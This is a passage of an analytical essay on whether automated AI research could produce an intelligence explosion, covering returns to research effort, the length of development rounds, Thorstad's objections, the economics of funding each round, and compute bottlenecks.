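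Forethought adjusted these estimates. It added a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems improved by about 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which gives an r of around 4. Improvements after pretraining, such as better scaffolds, multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Forethought's resulting best guess was an r between 1 and 4.

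Forethought then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because all the past progress happened while researchers had more and more compute for their experiments. In the outer columns of the table above, a thousandfold improvement takes a thousand years at 0.5 and 40 months at 2. The range shouldn't be treated as a statistical interval, because the adjustments are mostly judgment.

A newer analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models. Using the number of published papers as the measure of effort, they again got central estimates above 1, with language models highest. They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model training roughly tripled across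 the industry. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r comes out slightly below 1. (If a shortage of chips also holds back automated researchers, all their estimates fall by a factor of three, to below 1.)

Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in any of these figures. Research effort is hard to count because ideas move between fields. For example, language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out the academic research that the company built on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although progress may have sped up when models that reason at length before answering arrived.

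Ho and Whitfill also worry about the equation itself, which Jones designed for an economy where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply that number by orders of magnitude. The equation has no hard limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make enormous gains in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before planning the next. The equation also counts AI researchers without accounting for their ability. Ho and Whitfill note that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

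They would rather run experiments than refine the statistics. One experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improves the software. Another would measure how much past software progress came from better data, which AI researchers may not be able to produce just by thinking harder.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of keeping progress accelerating by itself, the chip design loop about 65%, and the chip production loop about 80%. The chance is higher still when all three can contribute. The 50% figure for software is reasonable, given that estimates of r lie both above and below 1.

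### The time each round takes

AI development happens in rounds. An AI system helps design its successor, which the company has to train and test before it can help with anything. The standard model instead treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in software immediately speeds up the research that leads to the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it changes which kinds of explosion are possible.

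If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years. Each one adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after ten years, however large the gains are. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length. A can reach infinity at a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date, which requires the time per round to approach zero.

The time each round takes also has to approach zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, each round takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. If rounds instead take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth, the total time grows without limit, even though each round is shorter than the last. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, found much the same threshold in models from 1999 and 2003. Speed explodes to infinity if the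 nth generation of machines is n² times faster than the first, but not if it is only n times faster.

By Ord's theorem, A has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it goes to infinity at a finite date, if and only if infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and the gains from those rounds add up to an unlimited total. Doing extremely well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, and almost everything depends on how fast the rounds shorten. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no asymptote even when each round multiplies A by 2^A. But if the rounds shorten very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, A has an asymptote even though the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

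The standard model leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds A². With one round a year, A goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after four years. This is much faster than exponential growth, because the percentage growth rises every year, but A is always finite. If improvement were continuous instead, with A growing at a rate of A² a year, A would be infinite after six months. Continuous equations can also produce the intermediate kind of growth (for example, when the rate of change equals A times the logarithm of A), but only in a narrow band of cases. Ord considers it the default form of faster-than-exponential growth when development happens in rounds.

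A minimum round length would change the worked example a lot. If each round doubles the software and no round can take less than three months, the first five doublings in the β = 0.5 column are unchanged and end after about 34 months. From then on, software doubles every three months, a sixteenfold gain each year. At 41 months, when the original model reaches infinity, software is about 170 times its starting level.

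How short a round can get depends on what AI is changing. In Ord's examples, a round takes seconds for a new scaffold, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fast loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Forethought is more optimistic about speeding up the slow loops. If researchers make training 30 times as efficient, they can train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Repeating this could in principle shorten training runs towards zero. Ord thinks rounds will eventually stop getting shorter, which seems more likely because any new model needs some minimum time for training and testing.

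He therefore expects an explosion to begin with ordinary exponential growth, driven by human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as the software approaches its limits.

A few years of accelerating growth therefore can't confirm that an explosion towards an asymptote has begun. An AI system whose measured ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would look like it was in such an explosion, but if the pattern continued there would be no asymptote. A measured r above 1 is evidence that growth is accelerating now, but little evidence of how long the acceleration will last. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds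 are getting shorter.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants that AI might approach human intelligence and start to improve itself, but he doubts that growth could keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so people who predict it need correspondingly strong evidence, and showing that it is physically possible isn't enough.

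Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in more people and money. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, whoever is working on it.

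The standard model includes this effect as β. The question is whether β is larger than λ, and the semiconductor figures suggest that it is not. In those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5. Forethought reports similar values, about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though it warns that both may be too high. So research productivity can fall steeply in a field where returns are still far above the dividing line. Drugs, farming and AI software may be different.

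Thorstad's distinction between local and global evidence is a better argument. High returns at one time don't show that returns will stay high through many rounds, and one would expect them to be high in early research. Ord's mathematics supports him. Measurements over a limited period can't establish what happens later without an assumption about the shape of the whole curve.

Thorstad uses the point against Chalmers, who defended the idea that smarter designers make proportionally smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing. The comparison also confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries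 may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did.

Nick Bostrom's argument for an explosion has a different weakness. In his model, the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of gain. To get growth towards infinity, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that computer capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which amounts to setting β to zero in the standard model. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. This is a sound criticism of Bostrom's version, but an explosion in the standard model needs only a β smaller than λ.

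His other main objection is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. One part of AI research that doesn't speed up would therefore be enough to stop an explosion, whether it is training time, the supply of chips or something nobody has thought of.

Defenders of the explosion have several answers. Researchers freed from every other task could concentrate on the one that is holding them up. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, although how far this can go with a fixed number of chips is an open question. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. And in the model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. These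 answers all depend on the bottleneck eventually being overcome. If some bottleneck never is, Thorstad is right that there is a ceiling on the speed of research, but the ceiling might still be high. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of human-only progress every year.

Thorstad also raises physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints affect the hardware loops much more than the software loop, which by definition uses existing chips. They affect where a software explosion would end, not whether one could start.

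His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than inputs such as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and protein-folding predictions. So for intelligence to grow exponentially, computing power or software would have to improve faster than exponentially.

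But whether improvement is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a fixed number of extra points always multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in points and exponentially in odds, and Ord sees no fact about chess that makes either scale the right one. He adds that choosing between a measure and its logarithm doesn't affect whether there is a vertical asymptote, because if one becomes infinite at some date, so does the other. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because, as Thorstad says, someone who predicts machines thousands of times more intelligent than people still has to explain what that number means.

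The standard model avoids the problem by counting AI labour instead of measuring intelligence, but this leaves out the part of Good's idea that interested people most. Yudkowsky tried to address that part in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thought the central issue was "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. The cycle of improvement would continue if these returns were high and die out if they were low.

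Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence from human evolution. Over a few million years, natural selection turned apes with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's into humans, whose brains are three or four times as large and whose practical abilities are far greater. He concluded that returns to better brains didn't fall steeply over that range. He also thought the history of science was a poor guide to self-improving AI, because human researchers have faced harder and harder problems with the same brains, whereas each generation of AI would tackle the next problem with a better mind. He didn't estimate the returns, but proposed that people on all sides write down the curves they assumed for those returns so that others could check them against history.

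This is a gap in Thorstad's argument, because his examples of falling research productivity all involve researchers whose intelligence stayed roughly constant. But the evidence from evolution is as limited in range as the example of Turing. It covers only the increase in intelligence from apes to people, and doesn't directly show how hard further increases would be.

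## How cheap must self-improvement be to keep going?

The standard model of an intelligence explosion starts with automated AI researchers already running on a fixed stock of chips. Somebody has to buy those chips, power them and pay for the experiments before a better model exists. So an AI that can design a better AI won't start a runaway process if each round of improvement costs more than anyone can or will pay.

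Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* compares a self-improving AI to an investor, which has to put its resources where they bring the best return. An AI whose laboratory paid all its bills could spend all its time on self-improvement, but it would have only that laboratory's resources. In 2026 the AI company decides whether each hour on a chip goes to serving a paying customer, running an experiment or helping train the next model.

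### The break-even condition

Let C be the cost of making the next model, V the cash that the current model brings in after the cost of serving its customers, and F the money that investors and lenders are willing to add. The next round can go ahead if:

C ≤ V + F

The cost of an improvement, C, covers research labour by people and AI agents, experiments, and the final training run and its tests. Its value to the developer, V, rises if customers pay more for a better model or if the model becomes cheaper to run. Self-improvement pays for itself when V is at least as large as C. Otherwise it needs money from outsiders who expect V to reach C or have another reason to pay, such as a government that wants the technology first.

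Whether the condition holds depends on three things: whether an hour of AI research costs less than an equally useful hour of human research, whether anyone can afford the experiments and the training run, and whether each round of self-improvement cuts costs or raises revenue enough to fund the next.

The condition has to be met again each round, because C and V both change. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Suppose a company's current model brings in $50 billion, its next model costs $40 billion, and each later one costs four times as much as the last. The table compares what happens if the cash brought in grows fourfold with each model and if it only doubles.

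| Model in use | Cost of the next model | Cash, if it grows fourfold | Cash, if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Second | $160 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| Third | $640 billion | $800 billion | (never built) |

If cash grows fourfold, every model brings in more than enough to pay for its successor. If it doubles, the first model brings in enough to pay for the second, but the second falls $60 billion short of the cost of the third. The process then stops unless investors make up the difference, even if the AI could have designed the third model. If better methods held the cost of every round at $40 billion, doubling would be more than enough.

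When the returns to research, r, are high, each gain in software costs less, so the condition is easier to meet. But a high r doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for the result.

### The price of an hour of AI research

Suppose an agent costs p dollars an hour to run and does q hours of human work in that time. Ignoring supervision costs, it is cheaper than a person if p/q is less than the person's hourly cost.

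In a research project that Anthropic described in 2026, agents ran for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord takes a price of about $120 an hour for a human software engineer from METR's data. At those prices, an agent breaks even if each hour it runs replaces about 11 minutes of the engineer's work. Leading AI companies pay many researchers far more. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $500 an hour for 2,000 working hours, the agent breaks even by replacing less than three minutes of the researcher's work for each hour it runs.

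The whole project was not especially cheap. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the same problem. If they worked 80 hours in total, their time cost $9,600 at the engineer's rate, about half as much as the agents, or $40,000 at $500 an hour. The agents were good value at either rate because they closed 97% of the performance gap Anthropic had set as the target, compared with 23% for the researchers. The agents' low hourly price let Anthropic buy ten times as many hours as the researchers had worked.

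OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the API prices outside developers pay, up from about $14 in late March. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, attributes the gap between the median and the 90th percentile to a few people who are comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly.

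At $120 an hour, the $600 a day that the median researcher spends on agents would buy five hours of an engineer's time. The $7,000 a day spent by a researcher at the 90th percentile would buy 58 hours, or about seven engineers for a day. At $500 an hour, the same sums would buy a little over one hour and 14 hours. The median researcher's spending is easy to justify, since saving a well-paid person an hour or so a day would cover it. At the 90th percentile, the agents would have to add nearly two days of such work every day to cover their cost.

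OpenAI's figures also give a rough hourly price for its agents. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940 a day. OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 agent-hours. That works out to at least $38 an hour, more than in Anthropic's project but well below an engineer's rate.

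However, the amount of work an agent does in an hour of running time varies. It may finish a day's work or waste the hour on a mistake. People also have to supervise agents. More than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

API prices are fair to use in this comparison if customers would have bought the capacity that OpenAI's research agents use. OpenAI doesn't have to make a profit on its own researchers, but chips that run research agents can't serve customers at the same time, so the API price measures what the company gives up. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand is growing faster than capacity.

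A company might also pay more for an agent than for an equally useful person, because it can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, while hiring a thousand good researchers takes years.

### Falling prices and rising use

David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the first AI that could fully replace a researcher cost $1,000 an hour and its price fell at that rate, it would be cheaper than the $120 engineer after about ten months, so the high initial price would delay AI research only briefly. The AI would cost $77 an hour after a year and $6 after two.

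The rate at which AI prices fall depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites one estimate that prices fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another estimate found a 24.5-fold annual fall for one set of maths problems but only about a threefold fall for a harder set. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives a figure close to Epoch AI's. It reports that Luna, the company's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, which is about a 17-fold fall.

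These prices are for a level of ability that AI has already reached. A company trying to build the next model will often want the best available AI to do the research, and the price of running frontier models has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the increase at between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

Ord asked in December 2025 whether the best agents were also becoming more expensive per hour of human work they did. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the time a skilled person needs for that task. He notes that over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the amount of text they generated per task about 100,000-fold. If the task cost and the time horizon both triple each year, agents stay equally competitive with people. If the task cost rises faster than the time horizon, the best agents become less competitive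 even as they become more capable.

Ord took his figures from a METR chart that plots each agent's time horizon against the amount it could spend on a task. Every agent cost less than the engineer at the most economical point on its curve. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents an hour there, and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Agents cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, and it failed half of them.

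Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from an older model's prices, so the estimates could be several times too high.

His method probably overstates the costs for another reason. METR's chart shows the most an agent is allowed to spend on any one task. That limit has to be high enough for tasks much longer than the agent's time horizon, because the horizon depends partly on whether the agent sometimes completes them. Dividing the limit by the horizon makes ordinary tasks look far more expensive than they are.

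METR's records of individual tasks show much lower costs. GPT-5 typically spent about $1.29 when it completed a task that takes a person one to two hours. Across recent leading models, successful runs near the time horizon cost roughly 3% of the human price, with no upward trend. These figures may be too low if agents succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks, but with a thirtyfold margin, agents could fail many times and still cost less than a person. The flat trend is consistent with the rising price of frontier models, because the cost per task can rise as newer models take on longer tasks, while the cost of replacing one human hour stays about the same.

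Failures matter more on long tasks. *Agent economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) models an agent whose cost per success rises exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of human labor rises in proportion to it. The exponential comes from Ord's idea that agents have a half-life, meaning that their success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. An agent that completes half of all 10-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. If a failed attempt is worthless, a company using this agent would pay for an average of eight attempts to get one 30-hour task done.

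If each attempt costs a tenth of what a person would charge, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to about 3.3 times its half-life, or 33 hours in this example. If the price falls another tenfold, the limit only doubles, to 66 hours. Doubling the half-life also doubles the limit, without any fall in price.

Reliability therefore matters more than price for long projects. Stakenborg thinks improving reliability much further requires AI that keeps learning as it works, a breakthrough that some people expect to take 5 to 20 years. That seems too pessimistic, since Anthropic reports that the length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. A company can also divide a long project into shorter tasks and check each result, so one mistake doesn't waste the whole attempt.

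Total spending can keep rising even when each unit of AI work gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something so much more useful that people consume more of it in total. In an extreme example, the median OpenAI researcher's daily inference rose roughly 40-fold in less than five months. Researchers may be using more agents because the agents are worth it, so the rise doesn't show that AI research is failing the cost test, but the company still has to pay for the added inference.

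### Experiments and training runs

Cheap AI researchers lower only part of the cost of a round of self-improvement. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute for training and inference. The other $2.9 billion covered everything else, including all staff. If free AI agents had replaced every employee and every other non-compute cost had also disappeared, Anthropic would have saved only 30%. At the Chinese company Z.ai, compute for research and training alone took 58% of spending in the first half of 2025.

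Companies rarely publish the price of a single frontier training run, but their total compute spending sets an upper limit. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for almost 550,000 agent projects at $18,000 each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Both companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so a training run costs less than these totals.

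That project used small models, and its result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale ones. A company has to test a promising idea at larger scales before risking a full training run on it, and those tests may cost millions of dollars even if finding the idea cost only a few thousand. Agents that produce more ideas could therefore increase spending on experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record in August 2026, though the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease, unless AI researchers learn to get by with fewer or smaller experiments.

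Companies can partly control the cost of a round, since they can use a better training method either to save money or to get a stronger model. Leading companies have mostly chosen stronger models and have also raised their budgets. A company that ran short of money could keep its training runs the same size and rely on algorithmic progress. Its models would improve more slowly, but self-improvement wouldn't have to stop.

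Some improvements don't need a large training run. A better scaffold or faster code for running the model can be used as soon as it passes its tests. Most AI companies can afford these rounds of improvement, although the gains probably run out sooner.

### The first capable system and its copies

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on. The amount of hardware available when the first capable system appears therefore affects how suddenly an explosion could start. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered this in response to a common argument for human-level AI before 2060. The argument was that processing power exceeding the human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, and that the software would follow about two decades later.

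Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because a powerful computer doesn't show anyone how to program an intelligent machine. In his summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg accepts that this is a real difficulty. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suggests that progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, in which case 10,000 people working for one year couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

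Shulman and Sandberg then argue that what happens when the first human-level AI works depends on whether hardware or software was the limit. If hardware was the limit, researchers will have built the AI as soon as they could afford a big enough computer. The AI will need nearly all of that computer, leaving little capacity for more copies, so the explosion can at first grow only as fast as hardware improves. If software was the limit, hardware will have kept getting cheaper while researchers looked for the missing ideas. They can then use what Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang" to run many copies at once, or faster and larger versions.

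Suppose the first system needs a $1 billion computer and its developers have $1 billion, enough to run one copy. If the software arrives ten years later, and the price of computing has halved every two years, the same budget would run 32 copies on the first day. A singularity would therefore tend to be more sudden the later it came. Sandberg considered a sudden singularity more dangerous than a gradual one, because society would have little warning and developers would have little time to make the systems safe.

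Language models don't fit either case neatly. Developers spend about as much as they can afford on training, as in the hardware-limited case. But training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can then run a great many copies. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the AI compute buildout could support more agents than the United States has workers. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

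Most of those chips are already in use. Axios reported in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. A company that suddenly wanted to run a million AI researchers would have to take capacity away from its customers and lose the revenue that pays for the chips. This would make sense only if the research was worth more than the lost sales. The modern overhang is large, but using it would cost the company revenue, unlike using the spare hardware that Shulman and Sandberg described.

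### Who pays for the next round?

Cheaper inference can pay for some research directly. OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to rewrite the low-level code that runs GPT-5.6 on its chips. Together with broader work on that code, this cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own "draft model", a smaller model that guesses several words ahead for the main model to check all at once. The resulting changes made text generation more than 15% more efficient, though people directed the process.

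For every $1 billion a year a company spends serving a model, a 20% saving is worth $200 million. A researcher who uses $7,000 of inference a day, 250 days a year, uses $1.75 million a year, so the saving would pay for the agents of more than 110 such researchers. A round of this kind easily passes the break-even test.

But savings alone can't fund a long series of increasingly expensive rounds. A second 20% cut would apply to a bill of only $800 million and save $160 million, and a third would save $128 million. All the cuts together can't save more than the original $1 billion a year, so the company also has to sell more to keep funding the rounds.

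Competition can lead developers to pass the savings on to customers. The day after describing these gains, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%, but left Sol's price unchanged. Lower prices help fund the next round only if customers buy enough more to offset them. At Anthropic, price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Higher use more than offset that reduction.

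Anthropic's customers were roughly paying for its current round of development. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its operating expenses, which include research and training as well as serving customers, were $17.5 billion. This left an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. About $2 billion of the expenses were non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Sacra reports that operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year.

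In the latest quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, but Sacra's ratios imply that its spending on compute and infrastructure grew by about 77%. Revenue per dollar of that spending fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. If revenue kept growing more slowly than compute costs, Anthropic would end up in the failing column of the table.

One quarter is weak evidence of such a trend. Over the whole year, revenue grew about 12-fold, much faster than compute spending. Anthropic blames the decline mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than its long-term supply. Sacra puts the amount at $5 billion. A company that rents expensive chips to meet unexpected demand is in a better position than one that has lost its customers.

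The next rounds will be much more expensive. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of that commitment. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company has to honour its compute contracts, but its customers can leave at any time. If demand stalled, V would fall while much of C stayed fixed.

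Investors have paid for much of the industry's growth so far. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 spent for every dollar earned. Anthropic has needed much less of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which reviews the company's filing to sell shares to the public, notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He also describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this may pay for a round of self-improvement that loses money, because it could lose the whole business if it stopped.

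Lenders have been willing to fund such plans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt funding a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion, which Google partly guarantees, pays for data centres.

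The interest rates indicate how lenders see the risk. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit compute in the near term. The evidence supports this, as long as suppliers such as Broadcom and Google, which profit from selling more chips, remain willing to take on part of the risk.

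The companies tell lenders that each round leads to a larger one. *The Scaling Sequence*, a discussion thread with Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI as saying that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". One objection in the thread is that if a person's hourly wage stays the same, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, so AI that can do it isn't worth more than twice the compute. But a model that can do longer tasks can also do many more kinds of work, so its market may grow much faster than task length.

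The size of the economy eventually limits this cycle. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its current annual rate of $40 billion, it would pass $2.5 trillion after three years. Capital spending on AI by all companies is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that a much faster expansion of compute production would require dramatic economic changes. For the cycle to continue beyond the next few years, either the cost of each round has to rise more slowly or AI has to make the whole economy grow much faster.

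## Could AI researchers make progress without more computing power?

The software loop has to run on chips that already exist. Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would improve if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. It might not improve much faster, because AI is largely an experimental science. Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they train a model with it and look at the result.

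Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and a useful experiment occupies 100 of them for a day. The company can run 1,000 experiments a day, or one each for 1,000 researchers. A million AI researchers could each run one about every three years. Running the AI researchers would also use chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists describe limits like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The elasticity of substitution, which also appears in Nordhaus's simulation, measures how easily one input can replace another. The constant-elasticity version of the function assumes that this elasticity is the same for any mix of inputs. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers.

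Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the research labour of people and AI together. R is the research they produce, which takes the place of research effort in the standard model. Then:

R = [γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

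If compute and labour have equal weights and both equal 1 today, R is also 1. With compute fixed, the effect of adding labour depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, s is −1 and the formula reduces to R = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/L). As L grows, the last term approaches zero and R approaches 2. The same limit would apply if each result took one day of thinking and one day of computing, because unlimited thinkers could remove only the first day. If σ is 0.8, s is −¼ and R approaches (½)^(−4), which is 16. If σ is 1 or more, R can grow without limit.

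| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 | 10.9 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 14.1 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Without limit | 2 | 16 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The ceilings also depend on the weight given to compute. With σ at 0.8, the ceiling is 81-fold if that weight is one-third, but about 5-fold if it is two-thirds.

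*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this formula into the standard model. If σ is above 1, the test for an explosion is still whether r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 when compute has a weight of two-thirds. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed staff of human researchers could then start an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

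### Estimates of the elasticity

Outside AI, economists usually find elasticities of substitution below 1. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought gives a range of economic estimates equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87. If the two inputs had equal weights, that range would imply ceilings of about 2-fold to 100-fold.

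Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity measures how much more compute a company uses per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads to about 2% more compute per researcher.

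Their first version measures compute as the raw amount of calculation. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace compute. Their second version measures compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs it could support. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

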